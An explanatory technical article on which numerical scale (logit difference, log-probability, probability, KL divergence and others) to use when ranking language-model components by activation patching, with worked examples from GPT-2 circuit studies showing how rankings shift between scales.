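# Which numerical scale to use when ranking model components by causal importance

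## How a component's causal importance is measured

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain these predictions by what happens inside the network, and an early step is usually to find which parts matter for a given behaviour. They alter each part, one at a time, while the model runs, measure how much the output changes, and rank the parts by the size of that change.

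To measure how much an intervention changes a model's output, a researcher needs a quantity to track. This can be the probability of the right answer, the logarithm of that probability, the margin between the right answer and a particular wrong one, or the distance between two whole output distributions. Each such quantity is a scale, and a component's effect on that scale is how much the quantity changes when the researcher intervenes on the component.

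Most current language models are transformers. A transformer's main parts are attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and MLP layers, which transform the information at each position separately. Both add their output to a running sum called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), expresses the stream at any layer as the encoded input plus everything that the heads and MLP layers have added up to that point. Here, a component is any part of the model that a researcher can intervene on, including heads, MLP layers and learned features (patterns of activity that stand for a concept).

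### Logits, probabilities and odds

At the last position of the prompt the model converts the residual stream into one raw score per token, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. If z(a) is the logit of token a, its probability is

p(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b)),

where the sum runs over every token b in the vocabulary. Adding the same number to all the logits leaves every probability where it was, so only differences between logits carry information. Dividing the probability of one token by that of another cancels the sum:

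p(a) / p(b) = exp(z(a) − z(b)).

The logit difference between two tokens is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If the logit for "Mary" is 3 higher than the logit for "John", "Mary" is about 20 times as probable as "John", regardless of how much probability goes to other words.

An event with probability p has odds of p/(1−p), and the natural logarithm of the odds is the log-odds. If only two tokens are possible, 1−p is the probability of the other token, and the log-odds equal the logit difference.

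| Log-odds | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 1.8% |
| −2 | 0.14 | 11.9% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88.1% |
| 4 | 55 | 98.2% |
| 6 | 403 | 99.8% |

The values in the first column are evenly spaced. Going from 0 to 2 in that column changes the last column by 38 percentage points, but going from 4 to 6 changes it by less than two.

### Activation patching

The standard way to intervene on a component is activation patching, which replaces the component's activation (the numbers it outputs) with its activation from another run of the model. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the method as three runs, which a researcher repeats across components.

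1. In the clean run the model receives a prompt that brings out the behaviour, such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". The right continuation is "Mary". The researcher stores the activations of all the components under study.
2. In the corrupted run the model receives a similar prompt with a different right answer. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right continuation. The output of this run is the baseline.
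3. In the patched run the model processes the corrupted prompt again, except that the researcher overwrites the activation of one component with the value from the clean run. Everything downstream then computes as usual.
4. The effect of the component is the output of the patched run minus the baseline, on whichever scale the researcher has chosen.
5. The researcher repeats steps 3 and 4 for the next component, and the whole procedure for more prompts, and averages.
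6. Sorting the components by their average effect gives the ranking.

Zhang and Nanda averaged over 500 prompts of the John-and-Mary type. They counted an attention head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the mean effect in either direction, so a head could also qualify if restoring it made the right answer less likely.

The calculation in step 4 depends on the scale. For probability, it is the patched probability of "Mary" minus the corrupted probability. For logit difference, Zhang and Nanda do the same subtraction and then divide by the difference between the clean and corrupted runs, so 0 means that the patch restored nothing and 1 means that it restored everything. KL divergence measures how far one distribution, Q, is from another, P, as Σ P(a) log(P(a)/Q(a)), which is zero only if the two are identical. On that scale, the effect is how much closer the patch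 brings the output to the clean distribution.

The general definition of a component's effect does not specify which scale to use. Barez and colleagues define importance as the change in M, "a scalar performance metric computed from the model output", and give logit difference only as an example. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) treats components as mediators, the intermediate causes through which an input produces an output. Its formula for a mediator's indirect effect contains a target metric m, which "can be any scalar value".

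The steps above put clean activations into a corrupted run, which is called denoising. Noising puts corrupted activations into a clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that denoising tests whether a component's activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, whereas noising tests whether the activation is necessary for that behaviour.

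Their example is a small circuit in which A and B feed into C. If C needs both inputs, restoring only one of them (denoising) has no effect because the other is still corrupted, but corrupting either one (noising) breaks the behaviour. Only noising then shows that A and B matter. If C needs just one of its inputs, the results are reversed, because restoring either one is enough and corrupting only one leaves the other working. A component can therefore rank near the top under one method and near the bottom under the other, even when both use the same scale.

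Ablation is similar to noising but needs no second prompt. The researcher replaces the activation with zeros, or with its average over many prompts, and checks how the model's output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer a corrupted prompt because the researcher can change one fact and keep the rest of the sentence the same. Patching then identifies only the components that process that difference.

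### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

The sentence about John and Mary comes from a task called indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used it to study GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. An IOI prompt introduces two people and then mentions one of them, the subject, a second time. The correct next token is the other person's name, the indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random.

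Across 100,000 such prompts, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The mean logit difference was 3.56, and the mean probability of the right name was 49%. A logit difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", so "Mary" would have a probability of 97% if these were the only two tokens. But words like "the" or "his" can also follow "gave a book to", and they take much of the remaining probability. The log-odds of "Mary" against all other tokens can therefore be near zero even when its logit difference over "John" is well above 3.

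Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads in seven classes. (Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.) A head "attends" to earlier positions by weighting them and copying information from those with high weight. Together, the heads find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

First, duplicate-token heads at the second "John" attend to the first and write a signal that this name has occurred before. Induction heads produce a similar signal less directly, using information that previous-token heads pass from each token to the next position. The S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10; S is for subject) carry the signal to the end of the prompt, where it keeps the name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) from attending to "John". The name movers attend to a name and raise its logit. On IOI prompts they mostly attend to the correct name, with an average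 attention weight of 0.59.

Two further classes of heads make IOI a demanding test for any ranking method. The negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to names but lower the logits of those names, which works against the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads hedge the model's predictions, which would limit the loss from confident mistakes. The eight backup name movers do not normally move the right name to the output, but they do so when the regular name movers are removed. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three regular name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, so judging these heads by that number alone would make them seem minor.

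The choice of corrupted prompt also matters. Zhang and Nanda first corrupted the second mention of the subject and missed most of the three name movers. When they instead corrupted the first mention and the indirect object, almost every variant of the method found all three. A fair comparison of scales therefore has to use the same prompts, corruption and patching direction for each scale.

IOI is still in use. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it with GPT-2 small, partly because the right answer is a single token, which makes success easy to score, and partly because new findings can be checked against earlier work on the model's heads.

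### The scales that early studies chose

The studies that established these methods used different scales. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for the components behind gender bias in GPT-2 and related models, and used a ratio of two probabilities. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to 13.1. They defined the effect as the proportional change in the ratio, here about 93. To measure a single component's effect, they left "nurse" in the prompt, set the component to the value it would take with "man", and applied the same formula. They chose a proportional change because the ratio varied widely between sentences. The logarithm of the ratio is the logit difference between "he" and "she", so an effect of 93, which multiplies the ratio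 by about 94, raises the logit difference by about 4.5.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) measured the probability of the correct answer to find where a model stores facts such as the location of the Space Needle. They added random noise to the encoding of the subject's name, then restored one internal state at a time. Over 1,000 facts in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state in layer 15 at the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 points. At that position, MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6, which is a large part of the case that the model recalls facts in its MLP layers.

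For IOI, Wang and colleagues reported the intact model's performance as both logit difference and probability, but they used only logit difference to find important heads. They patched in activations from sentences with three unrelated names, a form of noising, and looked for heads where this lowered or raised the logit difference.

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, used prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit ending above 32 is a sensible continuation. With dozens of right answers and dozens of wrong ones, there is no obvious pair of tokens to compare, so they summed the probabilities of the valid years and subtracted those of the invalid ones. This gives a number between −1 and 1, and GPT-2 small scored 0.817 on average. Hanna and colleagues then patched in activations from prompts whose start year ended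 in 01, and MLP layers 8 to 11 and head 9.1 had the largest direct effects.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) tabulates the scales that earlier work used for each task: logit difference for IOI, probability difference for greater-than, and negative log-probability for completing repeated text. ACDC, the paper's algorithm for automating the search, had to run on many tasks, and its main criterion is KL divergence. It works backwards from the output through the connections between components, patches each one with its corrupted value, and deletes it permanently if the divergence from the full model's output grows by less than a set threshold.

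Each of these choices makes sense for its own task, and a reader of any one study has little reason to notice that a choice was made. But different scales can give very different results. For example, in an artificial model with only two tokens, the logit difference in favour of "Mary" might be 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and −1 after the researcher patches one head. The patch then closes a third of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs when measured by logit difference, 24% by probability, 58% by log-probability, 60% by KL divergence, and less than 2% by the ratio that Vig and colleagues used.

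These discrepancies would not affect the ranking if switching scales stretched or shrank every component's effect by the same factor. But switching can change some effects more than others, so the order of the components may differ between scales even when the interventions are the same.

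## What each scale measures

Patching one component can change the logit of every token in the vocabulary, and GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. Each scale reduces these logit changes to one number in a different way.

In the formulas below, r is the right token ("Mary"), r′ is the wrong token the researcher picked for comparison ("John"), and P and Q are the output distributions before and after the intervention.

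| Scale | Formula | Range | Where it flattens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare logit | z(r) | any number | nowhere |
| Logit difference | z(r) − z(r′) | any number | nowhere |
| Log-odds | log [p(r) / (1 − p(r))] | any number | nowhere, as the logit of r changes |
| Log-probability | log p(r) | 0 or less | near 0, once r is the likely answer |
| Probability | p(r) | 0 to 1 | at both ends |
| KL divergence | Σ P(a) log(P(a)/Q(a)) | 0 or more | near 0, so small effects almost vanish |

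### A three-token example

Suppose a model can only output "Mary", "John" or "the", with logits of 2, 0 and 2. Their probabilities are 46.8%, 6.3% and 46.8%. As on real IOI prompts, the main competitor to the correct name, "Mary", is not a name. The table shows how four components would affect this output.

| What the component does | Bare logit | Logit difference | Log-odds | Log-probability | Probability | KL divergence |
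|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 2 to both names | +2 | 0 | +1.43 | +0.52 | +31.9 points | 0.418 |
| Adds 1 to "Mary" only | +1 | +1 | +1 | +0.41 | +23.7 points | 0.122 |
| Subtracts 1 from "John" only | 0 | +1 | +0.08 | +0.04 | +2.0 points | 0.022 |
| Adds 5 to every token | +5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The component in the first row scores higher than the one in the second row on five scales, but it scores zero on the logit difference. Both results are correct, because the first component makes the model output a name and the second makes it output the right name. A researcher has to decide which of these effects to rank components by.

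### Bare logit

The component in the last row of the table changes no probability, but a ranking by bare logit would put it first because a logit has no fixed zero.

The usual fix is to subtract the average logit, so that a shift common to all tokens drops out. Rushing and Nanda (2024) do this at every position in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. But the average gives each of the 50,257 tokens the same weight, however improbable the token is. If a component lowers the logits of half the vocabulary by 1 and leaves the logit of "Mary" unchanged, the centred logit of "Mary" rises by 0.5, even if none of the lowered tokens was a plausible next word. Heimersheim and Nanda call the bare logit somewhat unprincipled but say it tends to work in practice, often matching the log-probability without its flattening.

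### Logit difference

The logit difference depends only on the ratio p(r)/p(r′), so the probabilities of other tokens don't affect it. A model that gives "Mary" 70% and "John" 2% has a logit difference of 3.56, and so does a model that gives them 0.7% and 0.02%.

In IOI, some components only help the model work out that a name should come next. They raise the logits of both names equally, so the logit difference filters them out, which is mostly an advantage. This works because the researcher knows in advance which wrong answer is relevant.

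That knowledge can be incomplete. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) studied how Llama 3.1, Olmo and Qwen 2.5 models answer multiple-choice questions. It converted the residual stream at each layer to logits as if it were the final layer's. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X instead of A, B, C and D, two of the models sometimes favoured A, B, C and D at first and switched to the right symbols only in late layers. A logit difference between Q and Z would not show that switch, because it leaves out the logits for A to D.

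In the second and third rows of the table, raising "Mary" by 1 and lowering "John" by 1 get the same score, although the first adds 24 percentage points to the probability of the right answer and the second adds only 2. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two tokens separately to see which one changed.

### Log-odds

The log-odds can be written as

log [p(r) / (1 − p(r))] = z(r) − log Σ exp(z(b)),

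where the sum runs over every token b except r. This is a logit difference in which all the other tokens jointly take the place of "John". The researcher no longer has to name a competitor, and adding 1 to the logit of "Mary" alone always adds exactly 1 to the log-odds, at any baseline.

The log-odds of "Mary" don't depend on how the remaining probability is divided among other tokens. If a component moves probability from "the" to "John" and leaves "Mary" at 46.8%, the log-odds stay the same, even though the model has become more likely to output the wrong name. Because "the" holds most of the remaining probability in the example, the log-odds mostly compare the probabilities of "Mary" and "the". None of the early studies described above ranked components on this scale.

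### Log-probability

The formula for the log-probability is nearly the same:

log p(r) = z(r) − log Σ exp(z(b)),

except that the sum now includes r itself. When "Mary" is improbable its own term hardly matters, and adding 1 to its logit adds almost 1 to its log-probability. At 46.8% the same addition is worth 0.41, and at 99% it is worth less than 0.01. So the scale is close to linear while the model is getting the answer wrong and goes flat once the model gets it right.

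Language models are usually trained to minimise the negative log-probability, so this scale ranks components by how much each helps with the training objective on those prompts, which is a good reason to use it. Heimersheim and Nanda think the scale is broadly good but has two flaws besides the flattening. It cannot distinguish a component that raises only the logit of "Mary" from one that raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" together. It also goes up whether the logit of the right token rises or the logits of its strongest alternatives fall, and these probably involve different mechanisms.

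### Probability

Probability inherits both of those flaws and flattens at the bottom of its range as well as at the top. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026) derives how a small change in the logits carries over to it. If δ(a) is the change in the logit of token a, then

change in p(a) ≈ p(a) × (δ(a) − average δ),

where the average weights each token by its probability. The factor p(a) in front means that a token with a probability of 0.1% gains only about 0.1 percentage points when its logit rises by 1 more than the average. A component that pushes an already improbable answer further down barely registers.

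Wiegreffe and colleagues report both logits and probabilities, and their reasons for keeping probability are sound. Probability measures how an answer compares with the rest of the vocabulary, which determines what the model will output. It also puts different models on the same 0-to-1 scale, whereas their logits can differ in overall size.

Heimersheim and Nanda compared the scales by patching GPT-2 medium layer by layer on the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". Around layer 17, a modest increase in the logit difference produced a jump in the probability of the right answer. The log-probability levelled off after that layer, and the probability one layer later. The rank of the right answer jumped around layer 15, where that answer overtook its last competitors, and did not show the other changes. A researcher who saw only the probability curve could conclude that the model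 finds the answer around layer 17, even though the logit difference had been rising more gradually.

### KL divergence

KL divergence compares the model's whole output distribution before and after an intervention, so it doesn't require specifying a right or wrong answer. If the intervention adds δ(a) to the logit of each token a, we can derive what KL divergence measures in four steps.

1. Writing both distributions as softmaxes gives log P(a) − log Q(a) = log Σ exp(z(b) + δ(b)) − log Σ exp(z(b)) − δ(a).
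2. KL divergence is the average of this quantity over tokens, weighted by P. The first two terms are the same for every a and combine into the logarithm of an average, so KL = log Σ P(b) exp(δ(b)) − Σ P(b) δ(b). This is exact.
3. If the changes are small, the logarithm of the average of exp(δ) is approximately the average of δ plus half its variance.
4. The averages cancel, which leaves KL ≈ ½ Var(δ), with the variance taken under the model's own distribution P.

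People who compress models use the same algebra to estimate how much a small error in the weights damages the output. *SoftWater* (2026) derives the exact formula of step 2, and *IO-SVD* (2026) arrives at the variance. *Belief-Trajectory Energy* (2026) gets one eighth of the variance for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric divergence based on KL. That is a quarter of the KL value, so the two divergences rank components in the same order when effects are small.

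Reversing the sign of every change doesn't affect the variance, so a component that raises "Mary" by 0.1 gets approximately the same score as one that lowers it by 0.1. A uniform shift has no variance, so it scores zero. Doubling all the changes quadruples the score. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) states the same rule for interventions on hidden states, where the divergence grows with the square of the strength of a small intervention along a fixed direction. A component with a tenth of another's effect on the logits therefore has about a hundredth of its KL divergence, so a few components can dominate a chart of KL scores even when the logit effects differ only moderately.

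The weighting by P also makes the effect of a logit change depend on the token's probability. If a component changes only the logit of "Mary", by 1, the formula gives ½ p(1 − p), which is 0.125 when "Mary" has a probability of 50% and 0.005 when it has 1%. For the second row of the three-token table, the approximation is 0.125 and the exact KL is 0.122. For the first row, where two logits change by 2, the approximation is 0.498 and the exact KL is 0.418. Effects as large as the first row's are common in patching, so the variance formula helps explain how KL behaves but is a poor substitute for computing it.

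The derivation assumes that the researcher measures distance from the output before the intervention, as in noising and ablation. In denoising, the intervention starts from the corrupted run, but distance is measured from the clean run's output. Because these two outputs already differ, a small patch can move the output closer to the clean one or further away. The effect therefore has a sign and is, to a first approximation, proportional to the size of the patch. As a result, the same scale can show the direction of an effect in denoising but not in noising.

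KL covers every token, including those unrelated to the task, so a component that affects the choice between "the" and "a" gets credit on an IOI prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda note that KL penalises any departure from the original output, including improvements, which helps with circuits that contain components working against the right answer. They also note that it tracks a lot of variation the researcher may not care about.

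If the goal is to preserve the whole output, every part of it matters. Kangaslahti, Geuter and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Layer Patching in Model Size Interpolation*, build models of intermediate size by replacing layers of a small model with blocks from the larger model it was distilled from. At each step, their algorithm picks the replacement that brings the output closest to the larger model's, as measured by KL divergence. They chose KL partly because it doesn't require a particular task and uses the full distribution.

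### The case for logit difference as the natural unit

Heimersheim and Nanda argue that logit difference fits the way a transformer works better than the other scales. The model computes each token's logit by projecting the final residual stream, which is the sum of all the components' outputs, onto a direction for that token. Subtracting the direction for "John" from the direction for "Mary" gives a direction for the logit difference. Ignoring normalisation, the projections of the components' outputs onto this direction add up to the total logit difference, but probability can't be divided among components in this way.

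Their example is a component that always subtracts 1 from the logit of a name that has occurred twice. On an IOI prompt, it adds 1 to the logit difference whatever the other components do. They argue that a component can easily make an absolute change like this, but cannot easily multiply the logit difference by 1.5 or add 20 percentage points to a probability, because it would have to adjust its output to everything else in the residual stream.

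On the probability scale, the same component can get different scores on different prompts, because the score depends on the token's baseline probability. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. For example, it raises a token from 0.16% to 1.17%, or from 14% to 55%.

The argument is about mechanism, so it is stronger for a researcher who wants to know what a component writes than for one who wants to know what difference the component makes to the text. Heimersheim and Nanda present it as an intuition that works well in practice but does not always hold, for instance where a component's output depends on the logit difference it reads from the residual stream. The backup name movers are plausibly such a case, because what they write depends on whether other heads have already copied the name. Heimersheim and Nanda advise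 computing several scales, which takes little extra compute once the model has run, and trusting the logit difference most where the scales disagree.

### Damage that looks like recovery

A patch can raise the logit difference without restoring any of the model's behaviour. In the corrupted run, the model typically prefers the wrong answer. Suppose its logit difference is −3 there and +3 in the clean run. If a patch breaks the model so that all tokens become equally likely, the logit difference rises to 0. On the normalised scale that Zhang and Nanda use, this counts as restoring half of the behaviour.

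"Mary" now has a probability of 1 in 50,257, or 0.002%. Unless it was even less probable before, its probability and log-probability have gone down, so those two scales do not produce this false positive. Heimersheim and Nanda list it as a weakness of the logit difference. As before, the remedy is to look at the two tokens separately.

### Layer normalisation breaks exact additivity

Before the model computes its logits, a final layer normalisation (LayerNorm) subtracts the mean of the residual stream's entries and divides by their standard deviation. The division breaks additivity because the divisor depends on all the components at once. If removing one component lowers the standard deviation, LayerNorm scales up the contributions of all the others.

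Rushing and Nanda derive the size of this effect for a component whose output goes straight to the final residual stream. If S is the divisor before an ablation and S′ the divisor after it, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the component's direct effect.

The direct effect is the component's own contribution to the logit, measured with the original divisor. The formula also holds for logit differences. If the ratio S/S′ is 1.02 and the original logit difference between two tokens is 10, the first term adds 0.2. That is not negligible, since an attention head's direct effect often counts as large when it exceeds 1.

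To see how often this happens, Rushing and Nanda ablated one head of Pythia-160M and looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was greatest. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, and on all of them when they replaced it with zeros. Across models and many layers, they estimate that LayerNorm makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on such tokens, though they call this figure directional because the data are noisy.

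The compensation can reverse the sign of the measured effect. In one last-layer head of Pythia-160M, which has only the final normalisation downstream of it, zero ablation sometimes raised the logit of the right token although the head had been supporting that token. Rushing and Nanda suggest either avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation divisor fixed.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured each head's effect on the correct token's logit in GPT-2 small in two ways. One was the head's contribution with the LayerNorm divisor frozen, and the other was the change in the logit when they subtracted the head's output and recomputed the divisor. The two measurements differed by 49% of the average effect. The difference fell to zero after they fine-tuned the model to work without LayerNorm, which slightly reduced its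 performance.

Activation patching recomputes the divisor, so its measured effects on the logit difference are correct. But they can't be read as shares that add up to a total, because each patching score combines what the component wrote with a rescaling of what everything else wrote. This rescaling is larger on prompts where the logit difference was already far from zero.

### Components that change only confidence

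The rescaling is a side effect for most components, but some act almost entirely through it. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* describes one such component, a neuron (a single unit inside an MLP layer) in the last layer of a version of GPT-2 medium. It had the fifteenth-largest weights in the model, but its direct effect on the logits varied less from token to token than that of any other neuron. A last-layer neuron can only act through the logits, so its large weights seemed to serve no purpose.

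*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) proposes that the neuron works through LayerNorm's divisor. The neuron writes a large vector in a direction that the logits hardly depend on. This makes the residual stream longer, so LayerNorm divides by a larger number and all the differences between logits shrink. The order of the tokens stays mostly the same, but the distribution becomes more even. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution is spread, so the paper calls this an entropy neuron.

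Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, tested this mechanism in GPT-2 small. They set each neuron to its average value and measured the change in loss, once letting the divisor change and once holding it fixed. Fixing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For six entropy neurons, it made the change in loss much smaller, and in some cases removed most of it. They found entropy neurons in several model families, up to the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2.

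Baroni and colleagues identified the three strongest such neurons in GPT-2 medium. Ablating them increased the loss in the original model but had no effect in a version without LayerNorm, which was also overconfident.

The scales must give different results for entropy neurons. Suppose the right answer to two prompts is "Mary". On the first, the model is confident and right, with logits of 4 for "Mary" and 0 for "John" and "the". On the second, it is confident and wrong, with logits of 4 for "John" and 0 for "Mary" and "the". An entropy neuron then halves every logit.

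| Scale | Model was right | Model was wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| Log-odds | −2.00 | +1.89 | −0.05 |
| Log-probability | −0.20 | +1.80 | +0.80 |
| Probability | −17.8 points | +8.9 points | −4.4 points |
| KL divergence | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Averaged over the two prompts, the neuron has no effect by logit difference, helps by log-probability and hurts by probability. Log-probability best matches the neuron's apparent function. Stolfo and colleagues found that the strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 small slightly increases the loss when the model is right and prevents large losses when the model is confidently wrong. On repeated text, where the model becomes very sure of the next token, keeping this neuron at its earlier average cut the entropy by up to 70%.

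The logit difference can give such neurons a nonzero score. Many patching studies use only prompts that the model gets right, and on those prompts the neuron's effects all have the same sign, so they do not cancel. The neuron then looks like a component that favours "John", although it carries no information about names. Its effect on each prompt is proportional to the logit difference the model already had, which distinguishes it from a component that does favour "John".

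The claim that entropy neurons change only confidence is an approximation in real models. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, gave models a false statement followed by the start of the same sentence, such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". They then ablated the entropy neurons. In Phi-1.5, 2.5% of the answers that had matched neither the false statement nor the model's own knowledge switched to the false statement, compared with 0.3% when they ablated random neurons. A pure rescaling could not change the top answer, so these neurons must also slightly change the order of the tokens.

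Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which adjust confidence in a different way. These neurons raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of how often the token occurs in the training text, which moves the output towards or away from the overall token frequencies. Their effect on the logit difference depends on the pair of tokens being compared. If "Mary" and "John" are about equally common, the two changes nearly cancel and the logit difference barely moves, but the effect can be large if one name is a hundred times as common as the other.

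## When a change of scale changes the ranking

Two scales can score the same components very differently but still rank them in the same order. Changing the scale can also reverse the order of some components, as Zhang and Nanda found in GPT-2 XL. The causes of these reversals are easier to see in an artificial model with only two possible tokens, "Mary" and "John", where every scale is a function of the logit difference.

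### One prompt and two tokens

If d is the logit difference in favour of "Mary", then

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) and log p = −log(1 + exp(−d)),

and the log-odds equal d. Both formulas increase with d. If one intervention leaves the logit difference at 1 and another leaves it at 2, the second also leaves a higher probability and a higher log-probability. All components share the same baseline on a given prompt, so subtracting it doesn't affect their order. A ranking by signed effect on one prompt is therefore the same on all four scales. Saturation can squeeze the scores together, but it can't reorder them.

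Rounding can still create ties. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in machine learning, the probabilities for logit differences of 7 and 8 both round to 1.

KL divergence needs more care. If an intervention moves the logit difference from d to d′, and the probability of "Mary" from p to q, then

KL = log(1 + exp(d′)) − log(1 + exp(d)) − p(d′ − d).

The slope of this expression in d′ is q − p, so KL is zero at d′ = d and grows in both directions. Among components that all lower the logit difference, a larger fall always means a larger KL, so KL gives the same ranking as the other scales. The same holds among components that all raise it. But KL can rank a component that lowers the logit difference either above or below one that raises it.

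In denoising, KL measures distance from the clean run, so the effect increases until the patched logit difference reaches the clean one. KL therefore agrees with the other scales for both helpful and harmful components, unless a patch pushes the logit difference past its clean value.

### Averaging over prompts

Researchers usually rank components by their average effect over many prompts, and averaging alone can make two scales rank them differently. Suppose two prompts have clean logit differences of 6 and 0.5. Component A lowers only the first, by 4, and component B lowers only the second, by 2.

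| Scale | Mean effect of A | Mean effect of B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 2 | 1 | A |
| Probability | 5.8 points | 22.0 points | B |
| Log-probability | 0.062 | 0.614 | B |
| KL divergence | 0.057 | 0.236 | B |

All effects except KL are decreases. Every scale ranks A first on the first prompt alone and B first on the second alone. The scales differ only in how much weight they give each prompt.

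On a curved scale, an intervention's effect equals the change in logit difference times the scale's average slope over the interval the intervention covers. On the probability scale, the average slope is 0.029 for A's fall from 6 to 2 and 0.220 for B's fall from 0.5 to −1.5. Each unit of logit difference therefore counts about 7.5 times as much for B as for A on the probability scale, and about 20 times as much on the log-probability scale.

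The ranking can change even when the prompts have the same baseline. Suppose two prompts both start at a logit difference of 0. Component C lowers one of them by 6, and component D lowers both by 2.5. C has the larger mean effect on logit difference, 3 against 2.5. But D has the larger mean effect on probability, 42 percentage points against 25, because the probability on C's prompt is close to its floor of zero well before the logit difference has fallen by 6. Log-probability has no floor and ranks C first, by 2.65 to 1.89. KL also ranks C first, by 1.15 to 0.64. Ranking by probability therefore favours components that do moderate damage on many prompts over components that do extreme damage on a few.

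No such reversal could occur if each component shifted the logit difference by the same amount on every prompt, because the component with the larger shift would rank higher on each one. Real components often affect some prompts more than others. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) looked for the important connections between components separately for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts, where the model has to choose a singular or plural verb to match the subject. In GPT-2 small, the prompt templates fell into two groups. Prompts in the same group used much the same connections, but the two groups shared almost none. They also found that the connections depended on the template for IOI and greater-than, and in Pythia-160M.

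If a model is confident on one group of templates and nearly undecided on the other, a ranking by probability will favour the components that matter for the second group. The choice of templates also affects the ranking, because it determines how many prompts of each kind enter the average.

### Ranking by size

Some components work against the right answer, and a researcher may want these to rank highly too. The usual solution is to rank by the absolute size of the effect. A change of scale can then reverse the ranking even on a single prompt with two tokens. Suppose the logit difference starts at 2, component E lowers it to 0, and component F raises it to 5.

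| Scale | Size of E's effect | Size of F's effect | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 2 | 3 | F |
| Probability | 38.1 points | 11.3 points | E |
| Log-probability | 0.566 | 0.120 | E |
| KL divergence | 0.328 | 0.237 | E |

Signed effects would show F raising the output and E lowering it whether measured in logit difference, probability or log-probability. Ranking the effects by absolute size compares distances on opposite sides of the baseline, where a curved scale can have very different slopes.

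Which scales disagree also depends on the starting point. In denoising, the logit difference usually starts out negative. If it starts at −2, and E raises it to 0 while F lowers it to −5, probability still ranks E first by the same margin. But log-probability now ranks F first, by 2.88 to 1.43, as the logit difference does, because log-probability is nearly linear in the logit difference when the right answer is improbable.

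Wu and colleagues follow a common procedure in automated circuit discovery, averaging each connection's score over the prompts and keeping the connections with the largest absolute averages. Taking absolute values before averaging can change the ranking. If a connection raises the logit difference by 3 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 3 on the other half, its average score is 0 and it ranks last, but the average of its absolute scores is 3.

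In noising, a component's effects on different prompts cannot cancel in a KL average because KL is never negative, as Conmy and colleagues point out. Changes in logit difference can cancel, since they may be positive or negative, and this causes some of the disagreements between the two metrics. Those disagreements would disappear if the researcher averaged the absolute changes in logit difference instead.

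The same choice comes up when researchers score whole circuits. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) computes the fraction of the model's logit difference that a circuit reproduces, at several circuit sizes. One of its two measures is the area under the curve of these fractions, so a higher fraction is always better. The other is the area between the curve and 1, which penalises overshooting as much as falling short. On the first measure, a circuit that reproduces 130% of the logit difference ranks above one of the same size that reproduces 90%, but on the second it ranks below. The first measure suits finding the parts that help performance and the second suits finding the parts that reproduce the model's behaviour, which *MIB* treats as separate, equally valid goals.

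### More than two tokens

In a real vocabulary, the logit difference no longer determines the probability of the right answer. If s is the combined probability of "Mary" and "John", then

p(Mary) = s / (1 + exp(−d)).

If only two tokens are possible, s is always 1. If there are more, a component can change s, d or both, so a change of scale can reverse the ranking of two components on a single prompt, even if their effects have the same sign.

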